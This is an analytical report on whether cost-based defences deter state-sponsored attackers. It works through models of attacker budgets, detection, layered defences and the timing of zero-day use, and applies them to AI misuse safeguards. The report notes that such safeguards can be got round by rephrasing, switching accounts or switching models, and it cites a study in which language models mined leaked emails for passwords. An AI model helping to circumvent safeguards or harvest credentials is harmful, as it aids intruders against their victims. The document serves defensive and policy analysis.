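# State-sponsored attackers and the limits of deterrence by cost

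## Why raising costs stops criminals, and why states may differ

A state-sponsored attacker is an intrusion team that a government runs, funds or hires, including contractors who work to its orders. These teams break into computers to spy on governments, companies and individuals, and to gain a foothold in critical systems or disrupt them. Criminals break into computers mostly for money, and much of computer security deters them by making attacks cost more than they earn, even though the attacks remain possible. Security researchers often say that this defence fails against states, because a government does not need to profit from its intrusions.

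The claim matters to AI developers. The skills that make frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, good at programming also make them useful to intruders. Developers therefore add misuse safeguards, which are measures intended to keep a model from helping with harmful work. They train the model to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, check who their customers are, and reserve some models for selected users. Few of these measures make misuse impossible. A user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, open another account or switch to a different model, but each of these takes time or money. If spending more time and money does not deter a state, safeguards that only add to that burden will not stop it.

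Intruders usually get in through a software flaw or through a person. An exploit is working code that turns a software flaw into access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists; the term also covers an exploit of such a flaw. Even a team that could afford a zero-day often has a cheaper way in. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022), sophisticated attackers may invest in discovering zero-days, but attackers also go after known flaws on unpatched machines, and tricking people into handing over access is extremely common.

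### The profit condition

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a clear account of how cost restrains criminals. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from an old rule of security: a defender must block every possible attack, because the attacker will keep trying until something works. He points out that the rule cannot hold for everybody. Some two billion people used the internet when he wrote, and even two million attackers would have left a thousand users for each. Most users ignored most security advice and still escaped regular harm. Something other than good defences was protecting them, and Herley's explanation is that attackers have to make a profit. His condition for a financial attack is:

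E{G} − C > 0

G is the money an attack brings in. The E and its braces stand for the average over all attacks, including failures, so one large theft is not enough if a thousand other attempts yield nothing. C is the cost, and Herley counts all of it, including choosing the victims, breaking in, and turning access into money. If the gain were infinite or the cost were zero, the condition would rule out no attacks and the defender would have to block them all. Herley thinks neither ever happens, and argues that if attacks were free, spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

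People tend to overlook the cost of finding victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. He then needs a visible sign, such as an occupation or a postcode, that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everybody else. Few signs distinguish targets that well. Herley compares them to the mammogram, which after decades of refinement comes up positive only about 14.5 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it. His earlier paper with Dinei Florêncio, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), gives a simpler example: a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the names are worth. Defenders can make the search harder still. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the magazine version of Herley's argument, a tenfold drop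 in the density of profitable targets generally hurts the attacker more than tenfold, and fake bank accounts that waste a thief's effort are one way to reduce that density.

A thief with a stolen bank password still has to get the money out, and banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they notice them. The thief therefore needs a "money mule", a person who receives the reversible payment and sends the sum on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Mules are scarcer than passwords, which according to anecdotal accounts sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

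### One-time and per-attempt costs

How much a defence hurts an attacker depends on whether it raises a fixed cost or one that grows with the number of targets. The cost of attacking N people can be written as F + cN, where F is the one-time cost of building the capability (finding a flaw, writing the code, setting up servers) and c is the added cost of trying one more target.

Herley calls an attack with a tiny c scalable, because doubling the number of victims barely changes the total cost. Mass phishing and self-spreading viruses are examples. The cost of a non-scalable attack grows in proportion to the number of victims, because somebody has to research each one, write to each one or stand near each one's screen. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) estimates the difference using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about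 $2,800. If the campaign broke even, it also cost $2,800, which would pay for hand-made attacks on 386 people at one hour of minimum-wage work per victim. To match the spammer's income, the hand-made attacker has to earn roughly 900,000 times as much per person attacked, through a better success rate, richer victims or both. That is why most people never meet such an attacker. The spammer has no reason to be choosy. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley telling the conference where he presented the work that "you attack everyone as often as possible."

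The same campaign shows how a small added cost can put a criminal out of business. Suppose the spammer's costs are $2,000, nearly all of it one-time, which leaves a profit of $800. If a defence adds a thousandth of a cent to the cost of each message, perhaps by making the sending computer solve a small puzzle, 350 million messages cost an extra $3,500 and the profit becomes a loss of $2,700. The spammer can't recover by sending more mail, because each message brings in 0.0008 cents and now costs at least 0.001, so the campaign ends.

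A one-time increase would have been easier to absorb. If the defence had added $700 to the set-up cost and nothing to the cost of each message, the spammer would still have made a profit of $100, and could have spread the $700 over a larger mailing.

On the other hand, a charge of a thousandth of a cent per email adds up to only a fifth of a cent for an attacker who sends 200 carefully written emails to 200 officials. The attacker already spends far more than that on each target. The charge would be just as trivial for a criminal who worked the same way, so motive makes no difference here. A cost-based defence works only if the added cost is significant at the scale of the attack.

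Criminals do not always retreat when a defender first raises their costs. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a profit-seeking attacker who at first responds to a defender's rising investment by spending more. Past a certain level of defence the attacker cuts back, and at a higher level, called the Price of Deterrence, the attacker gives up. A defender who stops investing before the attacker starts to cut back has therefore raised spending on both sides.

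AI changes this calculation by lowering c. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers have so far had to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and a tailored attack on a few. Large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can do the tailoring, so work that once took a person an hour per victim is starting to become cheap enough to do in bulk. The researchers tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The most cost-efficient models could search the whole collection for $60 to $100, less than a dollar per employee. In a comparison with a conventional scanning tool, the model found over 600 passwords and the tool found slightly more than 300.

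### Where Herley draws the boundary

Herley applies his condition only to financial attacks, which have to pay for themselves. A tree diagram in the paper divides attacks into financial and non-financial, then divides only the financial ones further, into scalable and non-scalable. Herley keeps the older rule, to defend against everything, for what he calls "high-assurance settings". He does not list them, but a military network would be an obvious candidate.

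He later observes that many non-financial attackers have succeeded as soon as they get in, because a few screenshots or a copied file are enough. An intruder who wants a document doesn't need money mules, which removes a hard-to-reduce part of C. A spy agency that already knows which ministry interests it also saves most of the cost of finding victims. The remaining cost is that of breaking in, which patches, passwords and filters raise.

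Herley also writes that defenders with limited means are unlikely to defeat "unconstrained attackers". Some attackers in the non-financial branch are constrained, because an attacker can want something other than money and still be short of it. *The Economics of Computer Hacking* (Leeson and Coyne, 2005) gave special attention to hackers who work for fame. A teenager who defaces websites for the admiration of friends has no profit constraint but hardly any budget. Part of Herley's mathematics fits such people. Herley says that a budget sets the threshold for an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts. A team that can afford 100 attempts and needs five successes must meet the same threshold whether or not anybody pays for the results, unless it knows its targets beforehand. Herley leaves open which targets non-financial attackers threaten most, and his paper does not discuss governments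 as attackers.

Other papers exclude states from their analysis. Carlini and colleagues considered only attackers who want money, partly because they thought states attempting sophisticated attacks already had all the resources they could need. They also thought language models were unlikely to give such states much extra help, though they were judging the models of early 2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. *Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025), which proposes defending small networked devices by burdening attackers with puzzles and delays, also excludes nation-states "with unlimited budgets". Neither team measured any government's finances. Limiting a model's scope this way is reasonable, but readers who repeatedly see the same exclusion may mistake it for a finding.

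Apart from income, attackers differ in whether they want a particular victim, as the security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*. (An advanced persistent threat is a highly skilled intruder who runs long campaigns, usually for a state.) A criminal who wants a thousand credit card numbers does not care whose they are, so it is enough to be better protected than most. Raising the cost of an attack makes the criminal move to an easier victim, but an intruder who wants the plans of one particular aircraft cannot switch. Some of what looks like deterrence of criminals is therefore diversion, which does not work on a state with a fixed target. The state may still fail, or decide that the plans are not worth the trouble.

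Schneier's *Phishing Has Gotten Very Good* also puts the pessimistic view in its strongest form: "Against a sufficiently skilled, funded, and motivated adversary, no network is secure." The claim depends mostly on the word "sufficiently." Some level of skill and money would defeat any network, but a defender can't tell from this claim whether a given agency has reached that level, or would choose to use those resources against the defender's network.

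### The claim under test

Put together, the reasoning about states runs in three steps:

1. Attackers who seek profit quit when the expected cost of an attack exceeds the expected gain.
2. States need no financial gain from an attack.
3. So cost does not deter states.

The argument starts from Herley's condition, which correctly describes one way that cost stops an attacker. The next claim, that the condition does not apply to states, is true of most of what they do but not all. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists financially motivated activity among the things that state-sponsored attackers may pursue, and an operation meant to raise money has to raise more than it costs. Even where the claim is true, the conclusion does not follow, because cost might stop states in some other way. The argument needs a further premise to rule that out.

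When people say that cost barely matters to states, they may mean only that a state's intrusions don't have to make money. That is easy to accept, but it proves little. A fire brigade doesn't have to make money either, and its budget still limits how many engines it can buy.

People who say that states have "unlimited budgets" may mean it literally, that total spending can rise as far as the task requires. If that were true, cost could hardly deter a state. If it is false, an agency with a fixed sum has to give something up whenever its attacks become more expensive, and economists can model that without any reference to profit. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* illustrates an attacker outspent by a richer opponent with the example of the Soviet Union, which it conjectures followed the same curve in the Cold War arms race until its economy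 collapsed. The paper offers this only as an analogy, but the attacker in it is a state that ran short of resources.

The claim that cost doesn't deter states may also mean that each attempt costs little compared with the stakes, which can be true for one target and not for another. *Bicycle Attacks Considered Harmful* (2020), a study of how websites leak the length of passwords, assumes that a criminal attacks an account only if the payoff is at least ten times the cost. It assumes that a nation-state will in most cases spend between $1,000 and $10,000 on an account, but no more than the information inside is worth. If an account is worth $10,000, the criminal will therefore spend up to $1,000 and the state up to $10,000. A defence that raises the cost of breaking in from $500 to $2,000 stops only the criminal, while one that raises it to $20,000 stops both. These figures are assumed rather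 than observed, but they show how a state can ignore every price increase a defender has tried so far and still have a limit. How far away that limit is depends on the worth of the target and the cost of the tools, which exploit prices help to estimate.

The effect of frontier models and their safeguards also depends on whether state attackers are short of money or skilled staff. If states really have all the resources they could need, a model that reduces the money and skilled work an attack requires helps them little, and a safeguard that reverses some of that reduction hinders them little. If agencies are short of either resource, such a model lets them attempt more attacks, and the safeguard reduces the number of attempts even though it stops none outright.

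Economic models, government budgets and exploit prices are evidence about whether there is a limit to the costs states will accept. Records of states' intrusions and of how they behave under pressure show whether they act as if there were one. For frontier AI models, the evidence is AI companies' reports of misuse by states and tests of the models' safeguards.

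## Economic models of attackers who do not seek profit

Economists who study security have a clear model of criminals who want money, but no agreed model of attackers with other goals. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* observes that economic reasoning has been especially helpful against criminals who seek profit. Some researchers leave states out of their models. Others assume that the attacker has a fixed budget, dislikes effort or strongly wants to stay hidden, and each assumption leads to a different answer about what a defender gains by raising the attacker's costs.

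### Leaving states out

*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a humorous essay by a Microsoft researcher, says of adversaries that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad," Mossad being Israel's foreign intelligence service. A table in the essay lists remedies for three threats to an email account. Against a vengeful former partner, the user needs a strong password. Against criminals who want to send spam, the user also needs the sense not to click on dubious advertisements. Against the Mossad, Mickens suggests magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and adds that neither will work.

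Mickens reasonably complained that security researchers spent too much effort on exotic attacks and too little on helping people choose good passwords. As a model of a state, though, his joke is odd because the Mossad always wins, against anybody and at any price, and never has to choose between victims. The joke describes the position of a person whom the agency has already decided to pursue regardless of expense. It does not address how many such people there are or whether better defences would reduce the number.

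Singh and colleagues make a similar distinction and give figures. Their defence for small networked devices uses puzzles, delays, decoys mixed in with the real resources, and replies padded with useless data. In their baseline case, 10,000 attempts cost the attacker about $147, or 1.5 cents each. But the inputs they list multiply out to about $1,445, or 14 cents each, so their dollar figures are rough at best. Nearly all of the cost comes from waiting, which they price at $50 an hour.

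They expect the cost to be almost zero for a state, because an agency may treat its operators' time as nearly free and use hijacked computers to solve the puzzles. With 100 such computers, they estimate that each attempt costs about a tenth of a cent. They conclude that the defence alone can't deter such an attacker. It still slows the attacker down, which gives the defender more time to notice and respond, so they recommend running it alongside network monitoring.

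However, the hijacked computers do not explain why a state should be different, because the paper's "organized crime" attacker has the same 100 machines. That attacker also has $10,000 to spend, enough for ten million attempts at a tenth of a cent each, so a charge that small would hardly be a burden to the criminal either.

Threat models used in practice do not account for states either, according to *Nation-State Attackers and their Effects on Computer Security*, a University of Michigan doctoral thesis. It argues that defenders have mostly reacted to particular operations after they became public.

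Insurers also exclude some state attacks. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its underwriters to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting on or after 31 March 2023. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, policies must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security capabilities or its ability to function. A foreign agency that quietly copies one company's designs would not normally meet that test, though the exclusion ought to cover such intrusions if its reason were that nothing deters a state. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks* (2022) quotes Lloyd's as saying that such attacks can spread and that the losses could greatly exceed what the market can absorb. Turk (2024) again gave systemic risk as the purpose in *State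 backed cyber attack wordings*, a later bulletin to the same market. Correlated loss, in which one event hits most of an insurer's customers at once, therefore explains the rule better than motive does. It doesn't fully explain the rule, because a criminal's virus could spread just as widely and this exclusion applies only to states.

### A fixed budget instead of a profit

An agency that does not seek profit still has a limited budget. Suppose it can spend B in a year and has a list of possible targets. For target i, let c_i be the cost of an attempt, p_i the chance that the attempt succeeds, and v_i the value of success to the government, which need not be financial. Gilad, Pecht and Tishler (2021), in *Intelligence, Cyberspace, and National Security*, treat intelligence as valuable because it reveals a rival's capabilities and intentions and makes a country's own weapons more effective.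 Brantly (2012), in *The Decision to Attack*, analyses a state's decision to use cyber operations in terms of expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

The agency wants as much value as B will buy. It therefore works out the expected value per dollar of each attempt, starts at the top of the list, and pays for attempts in that order until the money runs out. The last attempt it can afford sets a cut-off, k, and the agency attacks target i only if

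p_i v_i / c_i ≥ k

(The ranking is exact only if single attempts are small compared with the budget. Otherwise some money may be left over that a different selection would have used better.)

A criminal who follows Herley's condition uses almost the same rule, except that he measures value in dollars and his cut-off is always 1. The state's cut-off depends on its budget and the other targets on its list. The more money an agency has and the fewer targets interest it, the lower its cut-off and the more it will pay for poor odds. If one organisation improves its defences, it moves down the list and may drop off it, and the agency spends the money on another target. If every attempt doubles in price, the order stays the same but the agency gets only about half as far down the list.

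A hypothetical example shows how a fixed budget limits an attacker differently from the need for profit. An agency has $10 million to spend on attempts that cost $100,000 each and have a 20% chance of success. It can make 100 attempts and expect 20 successes. If better defences raise the cost to $1 million per attempt, it can make ten attempts and expect two successes. A criminal with the same 20% chance earns $400,000 from each success, or $80,000 per attempt on average, so he quits if an attempt costs more than that.

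| Cost per attempt | Attempts the state can afford | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success if all attempts go at one target | The criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 200 | 40 | over 99.9% | continues |
| $100,000 | 100 | 20 | over 99.9% | quits |
| $1 million | 10 | 2 | 89% | quits |
| $5 million | 2 | 0.4 | 36% | quits |
| $10 million | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | quits |

When an attempt costs $50,000, the criminal is less constrained than the agency. He makes an average profit of $30,000 per attempt, so he can continue for as long as he can find victims, while the agency has to stop after 200 attempts. Above $80,000, the criminal stops because he would lose money on average, but the agency continues, making fewer attempts as the cost rises.

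The rise to $1 million cuts the agency's expected successes by nine-tenths, but it does little to protect the target the agency wants most. If the agency makes all ten attempts on that target, the chance that every one fails is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. If the agency can see the result of each attempt before paying for the next, it will stop at the first success and spend about $4.5 million on average.

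The 89% holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely. Ten attempts with the same exploit against the same patched machine are not independent, because if the first fails, so do the rest. In that extreme case, the agency's chance stays at 20% however many attempts it makes. Real attacks are often closer to this extreme. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) notes that when worms or networks of hijacked computers attack a given target today, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed.

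One-time costs reduce the number of attempts a fixed budget can pay for. If an agency with $10 million first spends $4 million developing an exploit, the remaining $6 million pays for 60 attempts at $100,000 each or six at $1 million each. A criminal might recover the $4 million from later thefts, but an agency with a fixed budget cannot.

When a defender raises the cost of one method of attack, the agency may switch to another. Suppose the agency in the illustration could also bribe an employee of the target, which costs $250,000 per attempt and works 25% of the time. At first it prefers the software exploit, which costs $500,000 per success, to the bribe, which costs $1 million per success. When the exploit becomes ten times as expensive, the agency switches to bribery, makes 40 attempts and expects ten successes, half as many as before. Making the exploit even more expensive would have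 no further effect. A single defence can therefore raise the agency's cost per success only to that of the cheapest alternative. For a misuse safeguard on an AI model, the alternative might be another model or a human programmer.

### Attackers who avoid work

Effort can limit an attacker as money does. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that an attacker will not build a new exploit while an old one still gives satisfactory results. A new exploit has a large one-time cost, and using it afterwards costs very little. As owners patch their machines, the old exploit finds fewer victims, and eventually a new one is worth the work. If the attacker looks ahead only to the next exploit, the best time to introduce it is

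T* = (1/δ) · ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · M ]

Here C is the cost of building the new exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, and M is the number of additional machines the exploit can reach. The rate at which owners patch is λ, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers revenue now to revenue later. A higher r or M shortens the wait for the new exploit. A higher C lengthens the wait, so raising the cost of an exploit delays it even where it does not prevent it.

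Revenue in this model can take forms other than money. The researchers mention admiration on hacker forums, and intelligence could also count. They also show that the all-powerful attacker of traditional security advice, who exploits every available flaw, is the special case in which C/r falls to zero. Saying that cost does not matter to states in effect means that a new exploit costs a state almost nothing compared with what it brings in. That might be true of some targets, but it needs evidence.

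Allodi and his co-authors tested the model on data from the security company Symantec, which had recorded attacks on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. When they compared attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Attackers preferred flaws that were easy to exploit, and they rarely built a second exploit for the same version of a program. The clearest exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The exploit code for one was largely a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to build. The model predicts that attackers will build a second exploit in exactly this situation.

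The model fits loosely, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The researchers also concede that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern. The difference matters to defenders because a large enough reward can lead attackers to speed up if they have been avoiding work, but not if they lack skilled staff.

Allodi and colleagues built the model for attackers who target large numbers of machines, so it does not provide direct evidence about states. They set aside specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets, which they describe as having the resources to find zero-days and tailor a whole attack. A busy government team also has reasons to reuse what works, but only records of its campaigns can show whether it does.

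### Attackers who want to stay hidden

A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years has to worry about detection as well as cost, because a defender who notices the spy can remove them. *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*, by LeMay, Ford and colleagues, simulates five types of attacker trying to break into the kind of computer system that controls power grids and pipelines. At every step, the attacker weighs the cost, the payoff and the risk of detection. The researchers gave the nation-state weights of 0.01 for cost, 0.40 for payoff and 0.59 for detection, and the lone hacker weights of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40.

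They then added a buffer network between the company's office computers and its control system and moved the database of operating records into it, so an outsider needed more steps to reach the records. The lone hacker gave up, because doing nothing scored better than any attack. The nation-state took longer but still got the records. The buffer did not affect a simulated terrorist group, which wanted to take over the control server and had a route that the change left open.

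The researchers chose the weight of 0.01 and nobody measured it, so the result does not demonstrate that cost stops hackers but not states. Their weights also make detection the largest factor in the simulated state's decisions, so a defence that made detection more likely would have influenced those decisions more than one that only cost the state money.

*Mitigating the Risk of Advanced Cyber Attacks* (Gilad and Tishler, 2023) models a capable attacker that spends part of a limited budget on research to keep its tools hidden. When the defender installs more powerful detectors or becomes more vigilant, the attacker generally invests more in stealth. Detectors that look for specific features deter the use of high-quality tools only if the attacker's budget is not substantial. Some common security practices may even leave society worse off by intensifying an arms race with the attacker.

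*Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of Advanced Cyberattackers* (Gilad and Tishler, 2024) models a defender who chooses between measures that block attacks and measures that detect them. The two can strengthen, replace or weaken each other. When the attacker's budget is extremely large or the defender's is extremely small, the defender should deploy only detection. A plausible reason is that a rich enough attacker can pay to get around any block the defender can afford. Singh and colleagues give similar advice, based on a very different model.

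Delay makes detection more likely even if the attacker's time is free. Lohn gives the chance of getting past n defences unnoticed as e^(−xn), where x is the time each defence takes to overcome multiplied by the rate at which the defender discovers intruders. With five defences and x = 0.2, an intruder has a 37% chance of getting through. If the defender doubles the delay at each one, the chance falls to 14%. The extra hours might not noticeably raise an agency's wage bill, but they would still prevent more than half of its successful intrusions.

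*Mitigating the Risk of Advanced Cyber Attacks* points out that an intruder who obtains privileged user permissions, or disguises malicious traffic well enough, may defeat many types of detector at once. A defender who relies on detection instead of blocking therefore needs some detectors that still work after an intruder has taken over an administrator's account.

### More attempts against more defences

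The number of successes that a fixed budget buys is Bp/c, so halving the chance of success hurts an agency exactly as much as doubling the cost. Lohn's paper has no costs or states in it, but it does explain how layers of defence affect the chance of success. Suppose an attempt has to get past n defences and each one fails with probability q. If the defences fail independently, the attempt succeeds with probability q^n, and the chance L that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

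L = 1 − (1 − q^n)^N

In Lohn's example, ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach across five attempts to about one in a thousand. Each further defence of the same quality lets the defender face about 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk, so a total of 20 defences would let the defender face about 21,000.

In the budget illustration, the agency had ten attempts at $1 million each and an 89% chance of reaching its one favourite target. If the target adds a defence that independently stops half of all attempts, the agency's chance drops to 65%. Three such defences reduce it to 22%. To get back to 89%, the agency would need about 88 attempts, costing $88 million. Defences that an attacker must beat all in the same attempt can therefore protect even a target that the state wants badly, provided they don't share a weakness. Two products that check files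 against the same list of known malicious programs will tend to fail together, so the second adds little protection.

An attacker who learns from failure does much better. Lohn considers a case in which a defence, once beaten, stays beaten, so the attacker can work through them one at a time. The number of attempts needed then grows only in proportion to the number of defences. If there are 15 defences and each takes about 20 attempts to break, the attacker gets through in roughly 300. But if the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100,000 such attackers gets through unnoticed is below 5%. If the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each attempt, it falls to about one in a hundred million.

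These reassuring figures depend on Lohn's assumption that attackers do not share what they learn, for fear that defenders might be listening. This may well be true of rival gangs, but the assumption is less suited to states. Teams inside one intelligence service can privately tell each other which defences they have beaten. If the defender has not made repairs in the meantime, a second team can then start where the first left off.

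Lohn wrote the paper to ask what happens if AI makes attacks more numerous and more original. If AI agents were creative enough to make every attempt different, attempts that now fail together could become independent. In the illustration, that would raise the agency's chance of reaching its favourite target from 20% towards 89%, even if AI made no single attempt cheaper.

### When the budget can grow

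A government can raise the budget above the illustration's $10 million when the stakes rise. A war or a rival's nuclear programme, for example, might justify unplanned spending. If the government is willing to pay whatever it takes to maintain 20 successes, the tenfold price rise increases its spending to $100 million and prevents no attacks. If the budget grows with the square root of the price, the agency gets about $32 million and expects about six successes.

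Even the profit-seeking attacker in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* spends more at first after security improves. If a state's spending rises after such an improvement, the defender therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the improvement has failed.

A government could spend the extra money for intrusions on satellites, human agents or soldiers instead, so it has to rank its options just as the agency does, but from a longer list. A larger budget also helps much more against one target than against many. Doubling the agency's $10 million raises its chance against a single target from 89% to almost 99%, but across many targets it buys only four successes where there used to be 20. The objection is therefore strong for the few targets that a government would pay almost anything to reach, but weak for the much larger number that it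 wants less.

A shortage of skilled staff, rather than money, may limit an agency. If it has too few people who can write exploits or run an operation, a larger budget will help only after it has hired and trained more. The fixed-budget model then works with staff hours in place of dollars, and a defence that wastes an expert's week can hurt the agency more than the dollar cost suggests.

Theory alone is not enough to determine which of these situations states are in. Depending on its budget, the agency in the illustration could behave like Mickens's Mossad or have to give up most of its targets. The papers that model state-like attackers assume values for the important quantities. *Mitigating the Risk of Advanced Cyber Attacks*, for example, sets the attacker's budget at 10 in one worked case. Going further would require knowing what agencies spend, what an attempt costs by the cheapest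 route, how often attempts fail together, and whether governments add money when prices rise.

The fixed-budget model also leaves out time. In the model, the agency buys and uses each exploit within the same year, but a real agency can save one for a better target, at the risk that somebody patches the flaw first.

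## When a state spends or saves a zero-day exploit

Using a zero-day exploit can make it useless. If the victim notices the intrusion and works out how the attacker got in, the software's maker learns of the flaw and releases a patch, and the exploit stops working wherever people install the patch. Even a well-funded agency may therefore keep an exploit in reserve rather than use it on a target it could reach today.

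Each time a state uses a zero-day exploit, it risks exposing it, which turns part of a one-time cost into a per-attempt cost. Suppose an exploit costs $1 million to replace and each use has a 10% chance of exposing it. Each use costs the state $100,000 on average, even if running the operation costs almost nothing. After ten uses, the state has a 35% chance of still having a working exploit.

### Choosing when to use an exploit

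Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), modelled an attacker who holds one exploit and decides each year whether to use it. The model has six quantities:

- The stakes, s, are what a successful use would be worth this year. The owner knows this year's stakes and how often different stakes occur, but not when they will next be high.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which the owner will use the exploit.
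- The average gain, G(T), is the average of the stakes in years when they reach the threshold.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that the exploit still works next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works next year if the owner holds it back.
- The discount rate, w, is what a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9, so a dollar next year counts as 90 cents.

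Let V be the value of the exploit to its owner over its whole life. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains G(T) on average and keeps an exploit that survives with probability S, which is worth wSV. In any other year the owner gains nothing and keeps an exploit worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) · [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] · wPV

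V is on both sides because the owner faces the same choice again next year. Collecting the terms gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with a die whose roll sets the stakes for the year. The table shows the results when Persistence is 0.8 and Stealth is 0.4.

| Threshold T | Chance that the stakes reach it | Average gain G(T) | Value V |
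|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 4/6 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best policy is to use the exploit on a roll of 3 or more, though using it on a 2 or more is almost as good. Using it every year means sometimes risking its loss for a roll of only 1. An owner who waits for a 6 has only an even chance of ever using it, because the flaw may become known first.

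The same algebra gives the price of a single use. Using the exploit is worth s + wSV and holding it is worth wPV, so the owner should use it when

s ≥ w(P − S)V

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so the lowest roll that meets the condition is 3. The condition resembles Herley's for criminals, with the lost future use of the exploit in place of money. Even an agency with an unlimited budget has to meet it, unless the agency can buy an equally good replacement whenever it loses an exploit.

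### Why criminals hurry and states can wait

Axelrod and Iliev point out that a criminal who sells stolen credit card data faces roughly the same stakes every year. If the stakes never change, waiting only delays the gain and adds the risk that somebody patches the flaw. The criminal should use the exploit at once and keep using it as long as it works.

In international affairs, a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same Persistence and Stealth, under the formula, the state now does better to wait for a payoff of at least 8. The die meets the threshold in half of all years, compared with two-thirds under the earlier payoffs.

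A more extreme case is probably closer to a war or a nuclear crisis. Suppose the stakes are 100 in one year out of 20, at random, and 1 in the others. An exploit the agency uses every year is worth 9.3, while one it saves for the crisis is worth 16.8. The agency can therefore be right to save its exploits, even though each has only about a 21% chance of lasting until a crisis comes.

A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a defender is safe. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because the attacker may be waiting for higher stakes.

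Defenders can influence both probabilities. Closer monitoring lowers Stealth. With Persistence at 0.8, cutting Stealth from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the exploit's value from 12.50 to 4.29 and raises the best threshold for using it from 1 to 3. The owner then stops using it in low-stakes years, so monitoring protects minor targets without making break-ins more expensive. Faster discovery of flaws lowers Persistence, which also makes the exploit less valuable but encourages the owner to use it sooner.

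### How long exploits last

The best public data on secret exploits come from RAND, an American research organisation. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* analyses 207 exploits that a private research group held between 2002 and 2016, treating the group as a proxy for a nation-state. It estimates that the underlying flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, using a statistical method that accounts for flaws still secret when the study ended. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

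Ablon also calculated how quickly a stockpile goes stale if its owner checks it regularly and discards exploits whose flaws have become public. In the median year, an owner who checked annually discarded 5.7% of the stock. With checks every 90 days, the figure was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years it was 40%.

A loss of 5.7% a year implies a Persistence of about 0.94. An average life of 6.9 years implies about 0.87, if the risk is the same every year. The two estimates differ partly because the first is based on a median over years and the second on an average over flaws. In the die example, with Stealth at half of Persistence, the best threshold is 3 with either estimate.

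Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections, and that comparing several private collections would have been better than comparing one with public knowledge. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says that critics of government stockpiles worry most about rival agencies finding the same flaws in secret, which the study does not measure. This gap matters less for the timing model, because a rival's secret discovery shortens an exploit's life only if the rival patches the target or tells somebody who does.

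Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured rediscovery among flaws that people had reported to software makers. They collected 2,679 records, nearly all of serious flaws, and counted a rediscovery when a different person or organisation reported the same flaw before its existence became public. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure rests on two duplicates among 57 records. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

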